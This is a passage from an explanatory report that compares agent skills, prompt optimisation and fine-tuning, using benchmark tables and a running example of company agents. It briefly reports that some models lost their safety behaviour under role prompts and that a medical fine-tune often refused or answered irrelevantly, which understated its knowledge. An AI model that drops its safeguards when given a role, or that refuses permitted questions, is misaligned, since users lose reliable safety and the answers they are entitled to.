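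| Domain | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
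| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

The rows for finance and office work are the most relevant to the company in the running example. Skills helped in both, but agents with skills still failed two out of three finance tasks. Law and medicine are not among the eight domains.

Individual tasks make it clearer where the gains came from. In one, agents had to use US streamflow data to identify measuring stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which gives the standard distribution used by US government hydrologists and the exact function calls for fitting it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. Another task concerns the holdings that hedge funds report to the US financial regulator. No configuration solved it without a skill. With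 a skill that explains where the filings are, how they are laid out and how to compare one quarter with the next, 68.5% of attempts passed.

The average gain of 16.6 points is an optimistic estimate, however, because it measures the effect of very good skills on tasks that need them. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills than without, and reviewers rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference. The organisers also chose skills from the top quarter by quality, which average 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

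### Exhaustive skills and skills that models write

Tasks with the most documentation gained the least. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by the length of their skills. Tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points, those with standard skills 21.5, those with detailed skills 14.5, and those with the most comprehensive skills only 0.7. The pattern was similar for the number of skills, with gains of 18.0 points for one skill, 19.0 for two or three, and 10.1 for four or more.

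These comparisons are across different tasks, so they don't prove that shortening a skill would improve it. Only five tasks had comprehensive skills, and people may write longer skills for complicated tasks. But the results agree with the experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which 89 irrelevant hints reduced the number of problems models solved.

Li and colleagues used three configurations to test whether a model can write its own procedures, which could save a company the work. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with those skills.

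| Configuration | No skills | Model-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The model-written skills did worse than no skills, but not always because their advice was bad. In the inspected runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of 12 agents never opened the generated files. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one workspace, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task. In other cases the second agent followed the skill, but the skill contained an error stated with confidence. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the generated script had limits so loose that it accepted its own implausible output, and it left out a cross-check that the human-approved skill included.

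The result suggests that nobody should put an untested, generated manual into the billing agent's prompt. The experiment does not rule out that a model could write a useful procedure, for example if a person corrected the draft or prompt optimisation tested several versions.

### Skills taken from public collections

The effect nearly vanished when researchers took skills from a public marketplace without first checking that they helped. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 software-engineering skills. A language model wrote ten programming requirements for each skill, based on the skill's content, and the researchers ran four configurations on each requirement with and without the skill. Agents passed 76.6% of the checks without skills and 76.9% with them. In 69% of the 3,920 pairs of runs, the skill did not change the outcome of the checks.

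Only six skills had a statistically significant effect, four good and two bad. At the researchers' 5% threshold, testing 98 useless skills would produce about five such results by luck, so some of the six may be flukes. The best skill's effect looks real, because it helped in all four configurations and on nine of ten requirements. This skill covers a library for handling configuration files and raised the share of passed checks by 17.7 percentage points. Without it, agents in half the runs wrote their own substitute instead of using the library that the requirements expected. The worst skill, on concurrent programming in Python, lowered the share by 17.0 percentage points. Agents copied its templates even where these conflicted with the task's explicit instructions, for example by putting required files in the wrong place.

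Several differences could explain why Han and colleagues found almost no gain from skills while Li and colleagues found a gain of 16.6 points. Han's skills had not passed a test of usefulness. Models also get a lot of training in software engineering, where skills brought one of the smaller gains in SkillsBench too. And each of Han's requirements spelled out its acceptance criteria, which probably left less for a skill to add. But the agents still had room to improve. Of the skills without a significant effect, 35 were for work where agents without a skill passed fewer than 80% of checks, and 20 of those 35 changed the result by less than two points.

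Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, reran the 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses. The original skills raised the pass rate in all nine configurations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. This is good evidence that the skills raise the pass rate, but the size of the gain is less certain, because GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness gained 11.9 points in this study and 19.7 in the original.

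On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. Some of these reversals must be chance, since each configuration had only three attempts per condition, but at least one has a cause visible in the logs. The task is to schedule exams, and its skills recommend integer programming, an exact but demanding method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved the task on all three attempts without the skills, at least once by a simpler search, but ran out of time on all three with them. GPT-5.5, also in Codex, succeeded on every attempt with the skills. In one run, its solver was cut off, and it switched to a simpler method and finished.

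The researchers then replaced the original skills with ones from public marketplaces. For each of 23 tasks, they picked the five most relevant skills from a collection of 37,596. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 36.2% with no skill, 49.3% with the original skill, and between 37.7% and 43.5% with the marketplace skills. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-27B, skills at three of the five relevance ranks gave pass rates below the 17.4% it achieved with no skill. The gap was only one or two runs out of 69, so the marketplace skills more likely had no effect on this model than harmed it.

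A skill can be relevant to a task but of little use. In one task, the agent has to clean up medical laboratory results in mixed units. The top-ranked skill converts medical units, but it works only if the agent already knows which unit each number is in. The main difficulty is inferring the unit from whether a value is physiologically plausible. The second-ranked skill includes clinical thresholds for this, and GPT-5.5 completed the task with it in at least one run.

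### Workflows and general principles

In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of skill make the most difference. They collected about 500 skills from well-known organisations, generated about 1,000 tasks from them, and ran 19 configurations with and without the skills. A language model graded whether each result achieved the goal and whether it followed the practices set out in the skill.

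Nearly all the improvement was in the second grade, which measures how well the agent follows the skill's practices. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, went from 59.8 to 88.0 out of 100 on this grade and from 93.3 to 97.5 on achieving the goal. The larger gain is partly a result of the experiment's design, since an agent that has never seen a house rule can follow it only by luck. But a company may want this improvement, because an invoice with the right total is still a problem for the billing department if it lacks the required second approval.

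Grades for following the skill rose most in domains where, according to the researchers, skills tend to contain concrete workflows. They rose 38.1 points for media and file processing and 30.3 for security and compliance, but 16.7 for testing and code quality, where skills more often describe general principles. The researchers conclude that knowledge is a good candidate for a skill if someone can write it as a workflow.

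The advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers compared averages for whole domains and did not test the same knowledge written both as a workflow and as a set of principles. The domains also differ in other ways, such as how well models do in them unaided. All the researchers work at Tessl, a company that runs a public registry of skills.

### Do procedures help by supplying missing information?

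A simple explanation for the contrast between roles and procedures is that a role affects only how the model writes, while a procedure supplies information the model lacked. This fits many of the cases. The flood skill names a statistical method that agents did not choose on their own. One skill that Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested gives the new name of a command, where agents otherwise kept using the old one. The explanation would also account for why most of the programming skills had no effect, if they repeated what the models had already learned.

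The part about roles is too strong, though, because a safety-monitor role changed whether models refused a request, not just their style. Roles also led models to make mistakes on questions they could otherwise answer. A better description is that a role changes which existing behaviours a model uses, sometimes for the worse.

The explanation for procedures is also incomplete. Agents without skills did much better in natural science than in finance, yet skills helped twice as much in natural science. If missing information alone explained the results, skills should have helped most in the domains where unaided agents did worst. An agent can fail for reasons that no document would fix, such as a slip in a long calculation.

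Skills give the agent information, but they also direct it towards one method, which is why the exam-scheduling skills could make a model fail when its own method would have worked. Many skills also include programs. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, and one of the patterns they found was a ready-made script with sensible settings. A company that pastes only the written part of such a skill into a system prompt should expect a smaller benefit.

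A proper test of the explanation would give the same model the same tasks with a role, with a procedure, and with irrelevant text as long as the procedure. None of these studies did this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain could come from the longer prompt, regardless of its content. That possibility is worth taking seriously because some reasoning models improved with any long role.

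For the company with three expert agents, the evidence still favours putting effort into procedures. The most useful content is what the model could not infer, such as the sum above which an invoice needs a second approval, the system that holds the approvals, and the format that the accounts department accepts. The safest way to test a procedure is to run the same requests with and without it, on the model and harness that the company will use.

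None of these experiments compares a prompt with a model fine-tuned for the domain. Hu and colleagues came closest with their ungated adapter, but they trained it on answers that the same model had given in a role, so it had no new domain knowledge to learn. The gains from skills are all measured against the same model without skills. A page of instructions can turn a model that almost never completes a flood analysis into one that usually does, but these experiments don't show whether training on past flood analyses would have worked better.

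## Prompting and fine-tuning the same model

Experimenters have to use the same base model for both methods to find out what fine-tuning adds over prompting. If a fine-tuned medical model beats a prompted general model, the cause may be the training or a newer or larger base model. When both start from the same weights, any difference in their scores comes from how they were adapted.

### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

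In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of invented facts. One copy received the facts in its context, and another received them as fine-tuning data. The pretraining data could not have included these facts, so the unadapted model could only guess. The test questions covered conclusions that follow from the facts but did not appear in the texts.

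In one test, the texts gave the name of a fictional celebrity followed by a description, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. The model then saw only the description and had to pick the name out of four. With all the texts in its context, it was nearly always right. The fine-tuned copy was nearly always wrong, much worse than guessing. The training texts had also put the description first for a second group of celebrities, so the fine-tuned copy had learned to complete descriptions with those names and chose them whatever the description was.

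In other tests, putting the information in context still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. One test used nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked about glon. On simple logical inferences, fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, and putting the information in context did much better than fine-tuning.

The researchers also wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names. The fine-tuned model could answer some reversed questions about these, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only one fact, and context hardly helped with these. Long contexts also caused interference, so the researchers included only an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets.

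Fine-tuning improved a great deal when the researchers had a model read the training texts in context and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training data. The resulting model often did better than the one given the facts in its context. The weights could therefore hold the knowledge in a flexible form, but the original texts were too narrow to teach it that way.

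Suppose the company's policy says that the head of finance approves invoices above €5,000. A billing model trained only on that sentence might fail when an employee asks what the head of finance approves. The company could put the policy in the prompt or train the model on many rewordings of it.

### Learning a pattern from examples

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found a clear advantage for fine-tuning on a different kind of task. They used artificial languages, in which grammar rules generate meaningless strings of symbols. Each of 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, received example strings either in its context or as training data, without instructions.

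The researchers then checked whether the model gave new valid strings a higher probability than near copies with one symbol added, removed or replaced. On their measure, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. With at most 32 examples in context, model families averaged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen.

In those figures, the two methods used different numbers of examples. With equal numbers, fine-tuning still did better in most models, and its lead grew as examples were added. In-context learning came close in a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

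The lead disappeared when the researchers changed one to five of the grammar rules and tested the same models on the altered languages. Both methods performed about equally, and they did well only on the language closest to the original.

This is compatible with Lampinen's results, where context did better on questions unlike the training texts, because the answers to those questions followed from the texts. Gemini could already reverse relations, and it could apply that skill to the text in its context. In the artificial languages, the examples don't indicate which rules the experimenters will change later, so a model can't infer the new rules from its context. For strings that follow the original rules, hundreds of rounds of training on the pattern help more than briefly seeing it in context.

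The models also differ. Ghosh and colleagues used fairly small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash had been. The tie on unfamiliar cases did not hold when Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on ordinary sentences. Fine-tuning then did better on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, although they suspect that some models had seen that dataset in pretraining.

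### Searching for a prompt with GEPA

A list of facts or examples is a fairly crude prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a form of prompt optimisation that turns failed attempts into written instructions. It works as follows:

1. The search starts with a simple prompt and scores it on a set of validation tasks.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool of candidates and runs it on a few training tasks, keeping a full record of the model's reasoning, tool calls and results.
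3. A language model reads the record, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. It diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. The new prompt runs on the same few tasks. If it scores higher than the old one, it joins the pool and is scored on every validation task.
5. When the budget runs out, the search returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA chooses which prompt to revise. It keeps the prompts that score highest on at least one validation task, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and picks at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. Always revising the prompt with the best average tends to leave the search stuck on one idea. Under GEPA's rule, a billing prompt that is best on foreign-currency invoices would be kept alongside one that is best on credit notes, and later revisions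 could build on either. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

The resulting prompts contain detailed advice. In HotpotQA, one of the tasks, questions require facts from two documents. The original prompt for the second search was a one-line request for a query. The final version includes instructions to search for what the first document lacks. For example, if that document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

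Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and gives attempt $i$ a value based on its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the rewards in that group of attempts. Training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task to train a LoRA adapter. The table gives the test scores for Qwen3-8B.

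| Test | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (two-document questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
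| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tests, and by 5.9 points on average. The large margins were on the two document-search tests. GRPO scored six points higher on AIME, which is about two problems in a set of 30. The difference on LiveBench-Math is too small to mean much.

These results are good evidence that prompt search can do more with a few thousand attempts. They are weaker evidence of the best that training can achieve, because 24,000 attempts is a modest budget, and Agrawal and colleagues cite work that used hundreds of thousands. GRPO also learns from a single number per attempt, whereas GEPA can use written feedback. The comparison did not include fine-tuning on example answers, which a company with a file of past invoices and correct replies would probably try first.

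Prompts can also be reused on another model. The prompts that GEPA found for Qwen3-8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0, while prompts found by a new search on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2. An adapter trained for Qwen3-8B would not work on a different model.

### Replications and longer training

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reran GEPA on two newer reasoning models. On 250 mathematics problems, GEPA raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and that of Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. It brought no improvement on HotpotQA, where the search for Qwen ended with the prompt it had started from.

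The HotpotQA results probably differ from the original ones because the set-up was different. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that already included the two it needed. In the original experiment the system had to find the documents, so better search instructions could make a large difference.

The replication also shows how easily luck can pass for progress. Suppose a search compares $k$ useless new prompts with the original on $n$ tasks, and the difference in score varies from task to task with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of them will appear to improve the score by roughly

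$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

Giummarra and colleagues estimated how much luck could contribute to the gains from SkillOpt, a method that edits a skill and keeps the edits that raise its score. In one run, SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 mathematics problems, with $\sigma = 0.24$, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 8.3 points. The observed gain was 6.0 points, which fell to 0.4 on new problems. In another run, the score on the selection tasks rose from 0.620 to 0.776, but the edited skill scored 3.2 points lower than the original prompt on the final test.

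Prompt search sometimes finds no improvement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3-8B endorse people's actions in the same cases as human respondents do. GEPA used about 8,000 evaluations without finding an instruction better than the original. People's reasons for approving of one action and not another may be hard to state as a general rule, in which case a prompt could do little to convey them.

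Prompts and weights can also be optimised together. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped create GEPA, did this in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. In each cycle, GEPA finds four to eight good prompts for the current weights. The model then goes through six rounds of reinforcement learning, with each prompt used for an equal share of the attempts.

The researchers ran reinforcement learning alone for up to 1,500 steps, or until it stopped improving. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the accuracy at which it would level off:

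| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | Prompts and weights together |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking hard claims against documents | 17.3% | 25.0% |

These are estimates, but the combined method's highest measured accuracy was also better on all three tasks. On two of them, the method matched reinforcement learning's best result in a third of the training steps.

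The combined method's best performance was also higher than that of GEPA alone. Tiwari and colleagues write that optimising the context typically cannot match the gains from updating the weights. This is a more cautious view of prompts than the original GEPA results suggest. The length of training probably explains much of the difference, because prompt search improves quickly and then levels off, while training can keep improving for much longer.

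### Medical models against their own base models

Many medical language models are general models that developers trained further on medical text, mostly research articles. Unlike fine-tuning on example answers, this training may not include any examples of the task. The company in the running example might consider such a model for its medical-benefits agent.

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medically adapted models with their base models on 13 sets of medical questions. For each model and question set, they tried 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples, and used separate questions to select the best one. They counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant.

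With three worked examples in the prompt, only two of the seven medical models beat their general versions more often than they lost to them. Across all models and question sets, the medical version won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Without worked examples, two models also won more often than they lost, but only BioMistral-7B did so in both settings, and its absolute scores were fairly low.

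The separate prompts made a large difference to this result. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a prompt chosen to suit only the medical model, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss, the medical models' win rate without worked examples rose from 9.4% to 70.5%. Even trivial formatting can matter. On one set of questions, a medical model did best when the word "Question" had two asterisks on each side and an equals sign after it, while its base model did best with three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. A developer who tunes the prompt for a new model and reuses it for the old one can easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an improvement in the model.

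One likely reason for the small gains is that general models were already trained on much of the same material. Jeong and colleagues point out that common pretraining datasets often include PubMed, the main source of text for almost all the medical models.

A longer version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), added three more models and questions about real clinical notes. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models lost 56.7% of the comparisons with their base models on clinical notes and won 26.7%. The researchers then fine-tuned both the medical and base models on the training questions for each task. After fine-tuning, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher on knowledge questions, and 90.7% of the comparisons on clinical notes were ties.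 A company with its own training examples would therefore lose little by starting from a general model.

Newer medical models look better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The scores below are win rates on the benchmarks with checkable answers, and reflect how often a model does better than the others. The last two columns give processor time in hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

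| Medical model | Base model | Base score | Medical score | Base hours | Medical hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | 2.8 | 24.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | 6.3 | 40.3 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 | 17.4 | 69.2 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 | 5.7 | 47.1 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 | 403.0 | 241.2 |

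The two MedGemma models give the clearest evidence of a gain. The result for AntAngelMed is less certain, because another table in the same paper lists its score as 0.489 and its base model's as 0.487. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its base is not, so the comparison mixes the effects of medical training and of learning to reason at length. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general reasoning model of similar size, scored slightly higher than Baichuan-M2, at 0.559. Baichuan-M3 did no better than its base on checkable questions but clearly better on open-ended ones, scoring 0.568 against 0.516.

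The first four medical models in the table used between four and nine times as much processor time as their base models. Warner and colleagues didn't tune the software equally well for every model, but a difference this large suggests that the medical models wrote much longer answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from more reasoning rather than more medical knowledge. Warner and colleagues also used one prompt per benchmark for all models, whereas Jeong and colleagues adapted the prompt to each model. Medical training now seems to help some models, but it is still unclear how much of their lead would remain if the base models had well-chosen prompts.

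### What training can damage

Fine-tuning for one task can make it harder for the model to learn the next. Tiwari and colleagues first trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then trained it to check claims against documents. Its accuracy on the second task fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. When the mathematics training adjusted both prompts and weights, the model learned the second task about as well as the base model did.

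The damage was much smaller when the first task was physics. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone reached 19.9% on the second task, against 24.2% for the combined method. In a third experiment, one model was trained on three tasks in a row, for 200 steps each. On the second task, predicting a program's output, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5% to 21.1% at best, while the combined method reached 39.8%.

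The researchers connect this damage to how far training moves a model from its base. They measure that distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each next token. At the same accuracy, the combined method's KL divergence was up to 70% lower, presumably because the prompt supplied part of what the model needed for the task. This matters most to a company that wants to train a single model on billing, then on contracts, then on health benefits. Giving each expert agent its own adapter would avoid the problem, since every adapter starts from the unchanged base model.

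Training can also weaken a model's ability to answer in the requested form. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, the medical model BioMedGPT-LM-7B did worse than its base model on every set of clinical-note questions when given no worked examples. It often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When the researchers restricted its output to the answer letters, it outperformed its base on half of the sets. Its replies had evidently understated its knowledge, although a lack of guidance on how to prompt the model may have contributed to its poor results. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical fine-tunes and small models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, even when their answers were correct.

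Safety behaviour can disappear too, as it did in the two reasoning models that Hu and colleagues tested with role prompts.

An optimised prompt can have side effects of its own. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied ways to make models notice false assumptions in questions. GEPA's prompts were among the most successful, but methods that caught more false assumptions also tended to "correct" more questions that had none. The researchers estimate that only about 13% of real questions contain a false assumption. At that rate, just asking the model to answer gave the best results overall. A company can undo this kind of damage by restoring the old prompt, or by switching off the adapter if it trained one. After full fine-tuning, it can do so only if it kept a copy of the original weights.

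### How data, novelty and strict output affect the choice

Putting examples in the prompt is usually the sensible first step when there are no more than a few dozen. In the artificial languages, the best models learned nearly as much from examples in the prompt as from fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did better as the number of examples reached the hundreds. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a made-up mathematical procedure, where prompting had the greatest advantage when examples were few. Several hundred is only a rough threshold for a real billing task, which may be easier or harder to learn than a grammar.

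Prompt search is useful when a company has some data but not enough data or computing power for a long training run, particularly if it can explain why an answer was wrong. In the original experiments, GEPA found its best prompts after 79 to 737 attempts on training tasks, although it used most of its total budget to check candidate prompts. With enough data and computing power for a long training run, changing the weights is likely to reach a higher score, and Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest optimising the prompt as well.

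New facts that the model has to reason with, such as this year's health plan, belong in the context. Unfamiliar notation is a better reason to fine-tune. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but wrote it in tokens the model had rarely seen in pretraining, in-context learning did worst, while fine-tuning held up much better. A billing system full of unusual internal codes might cause the same difficulty. If the material is already common in pretraining, as medical research is, more training on it may add very little.

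A model doesn't always need training to produce output in a strict format. In the replication by Giummarra and colleagues, most of DeepSeek's gain in mathematics came from giving complete final answers in a form the grading program could read. A prompt can get a model to do this when somebody can state the format. Training works better when the rules are hard to write down and there are many correct examples, as in the artificial languages, where one wrong symbol made a string invalid. The training answers should then follow the exact format the accounts department needs, because further training on other material can make a model worse at following that format.

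## A prompted general model against a separately built specialist

A company buying an assistant usually chooses between products, such as a large general model it can prompt and a different, often smaller, model trained for medicine, law or finance. It rarely compares two versions of the same weights, so tests between such products are closer to its decision than experiments on a single base model.

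### Medprompt

In 2023, many researchers assumed that a general model could not match a specialist without special training. The leading medical specialist was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested the assumption with GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt. It answers multiple-choice questions as follows:

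1. Before the test, GPT-4 works through a training set of questions with known answers and writes out its reasoning for each. The program discards every question that GPT-4 gets wrong and stores the rest, each with an embedding.
2. When a new question arrives, the program finds the five stored questions with the most similar embeddings. It puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's own reasoning and answers.
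3. The program shuffles the answer choices, and GPT-4 reasons its way to one of them.
4. The third step runs five times, with the choices in a new order each time, and the most frequent answer wins.

The answer options are shuffled because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list. A model that can answer the question correctly should pick the right option in any position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on nine datasets, the last six of which are parts of MMLU.

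| Test | GPT-4, five fixed examples | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 81.4 | 90.2 | 86.5 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 75.2 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.4 | 79.1 | 72.3 |
| Clinical knowledge | 86.4 | 95.8 | 88.7 |
| Medical genetics | 92.0 | 98.0 | 92.0 |
| Anatomy | 80.0 | 89.6 | 84.4 |
| Professional medicine | 93.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
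| College biology | 95.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| College medicine | 76.9 | 89.0 | 83.2 |

GPT-4 with Medprompt scored higher than Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine datasets and tied on the other, though its lead on PubMedQA was a single question out of 500. On MedQA, its error rate was 9.8%, 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's 13.5%. With only five fixed examples instead of the full Medprompt procedure, GPT-4 scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine datasets.

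On MedQA, written reasoning added 3.4 points, worked examples 2.2 and the shuffled vote another 2.2. These figures are approximate because each step's contribution depends on the order in which the researchers added the steps. In a separate test, examples with GPT-4's own reasoning gave 86.9% accuracy, against 83.8% for the examples that experts had written for Med-PaLM 2. Nori and colleagues also held out a fifth of each dataset until the method was final. Medprompt did slightly better on those questions than on the rest, so they had not just tuned it to the questions they could see.

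Medprompt needs far more than a system prompt. It draws on labelled training questions, of which MedQA has more than 9,000, and calls the model five times per question, compared with as many as 44 times for Med-PaLM 2. Both systems used labelled medical questions, but Medprompt put them in the context, while Med-PaLM 2 was fine-tuned on them. They also started from different base models, so the result doesn't show that Medprompt would have beaten a fine-tuned GPT-4.

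None of Medprompt's steps is specific to medicine. On eight other tests, including law, accounting and nursing, it scored an average of 7.3 points higher than a bare instruction. To use Medprompt for the medical-benefits agent, the company would need a file of past questions with verified answers. It would also have to replace the vote, since five letters to an employee will almost never be identical. The researchers suggest picking the letter most similar to the others, but they did not test this.

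### The same exams with a reasoning model

A year later, a newer model had made much of the procedure unnecessary. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. With a simple instruction and no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA. It beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on eight of nine tests and scored lower only on clinical knowledge (93.6% against 95.8%).

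Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered o1-preview's accuracy on MedQA. Voting still helped on every test, and so did telling the model to reason for longer. A company with a reasoning model should therefore check whether its thirty sample replies help before paying to send them with every request.

Answers to public exams may have leaked into a model's training data. The follow-up included 275 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the model's training data ended. The model scored 98.2%, and people need about 80% to pass, so memorised answers probably don't explain its performance. By then, models had little room left to improve on MedQA. Google researchers had found wrong labels and missing information in some of its questions, so 96% may be close to the highest score a model can fairly get.

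### LoRA Land

LoRA Land is the best-known result in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of 31 tasks on each of ten open models with 2 to 8 billion weights, then compared the 310 adapted models with GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best adapted model for each task scored 0.756 on average, compared with 0.661 for GPT-4.

That margin of 9.5 points overstates the small models' advantage, because it uses the best of ten models for each task, chosen after the test. A company would normally settle on one base model. Adapted versions of the best one, Zephyr-7B, averaged 0.742 and beat GPT-4 on 27 tasks. The average over all 310 adapted models was 0.688, less than three points ahead of GPT-4.

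| Task | Best adapted model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| MMLU | 0.589 | 0.774 |
| Science questions | 0.915 | 0.947 |
| Sorting customer-support calls | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Finding names of chemicals and diseases | 0.972 | 0.890 |
| Primary-school mathematics | 0.569 | 0.373 |
| Sorting legal documents | 0.683 | 0.305 |
| Mood of tweets about COVID-19 | 0.843 | 0.309 |
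| Topics of Reuters news articles | 0.479 | 0.014 |

GPT-4 stayed ahead on six tasks. Its large leads were in programming and MMLU, which require wide knowledge or many kinds of skill. The small models did better on most of the narrow tasks, where the output is a label or follows a set form. Sorting support calls was an exception relevant to routing, because GPT-4 got every call right without fine-tuning and an adapter could not improve on that.

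Some of GPT-4's low scores look like failures of the prompt. The researchers deliberately used simple instructions with at most one example and did not tune them. GPT-4 can pass a medical licensing exam, so it should be able to solve more than the 37% of primary-school mathematics problems it solved here. For the Reuters articles, the score measures overlap with the exact words of the reference labels, so a sensible topic that is worded differently scores close to zero. The small models had learned the expected wording from 13,625 training articles.

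Medprompt and LoRA Land therefore differ both in their tasks and in how hard the researchers worked on the general model's prompt. The researchers' employers also had a stake in the outcome. Medprompt came from Microsoft and OpenAI, and LoRA Land came from Predibase, which sells fine-tuning.

### Open reasoning and broad knowledge in 2026

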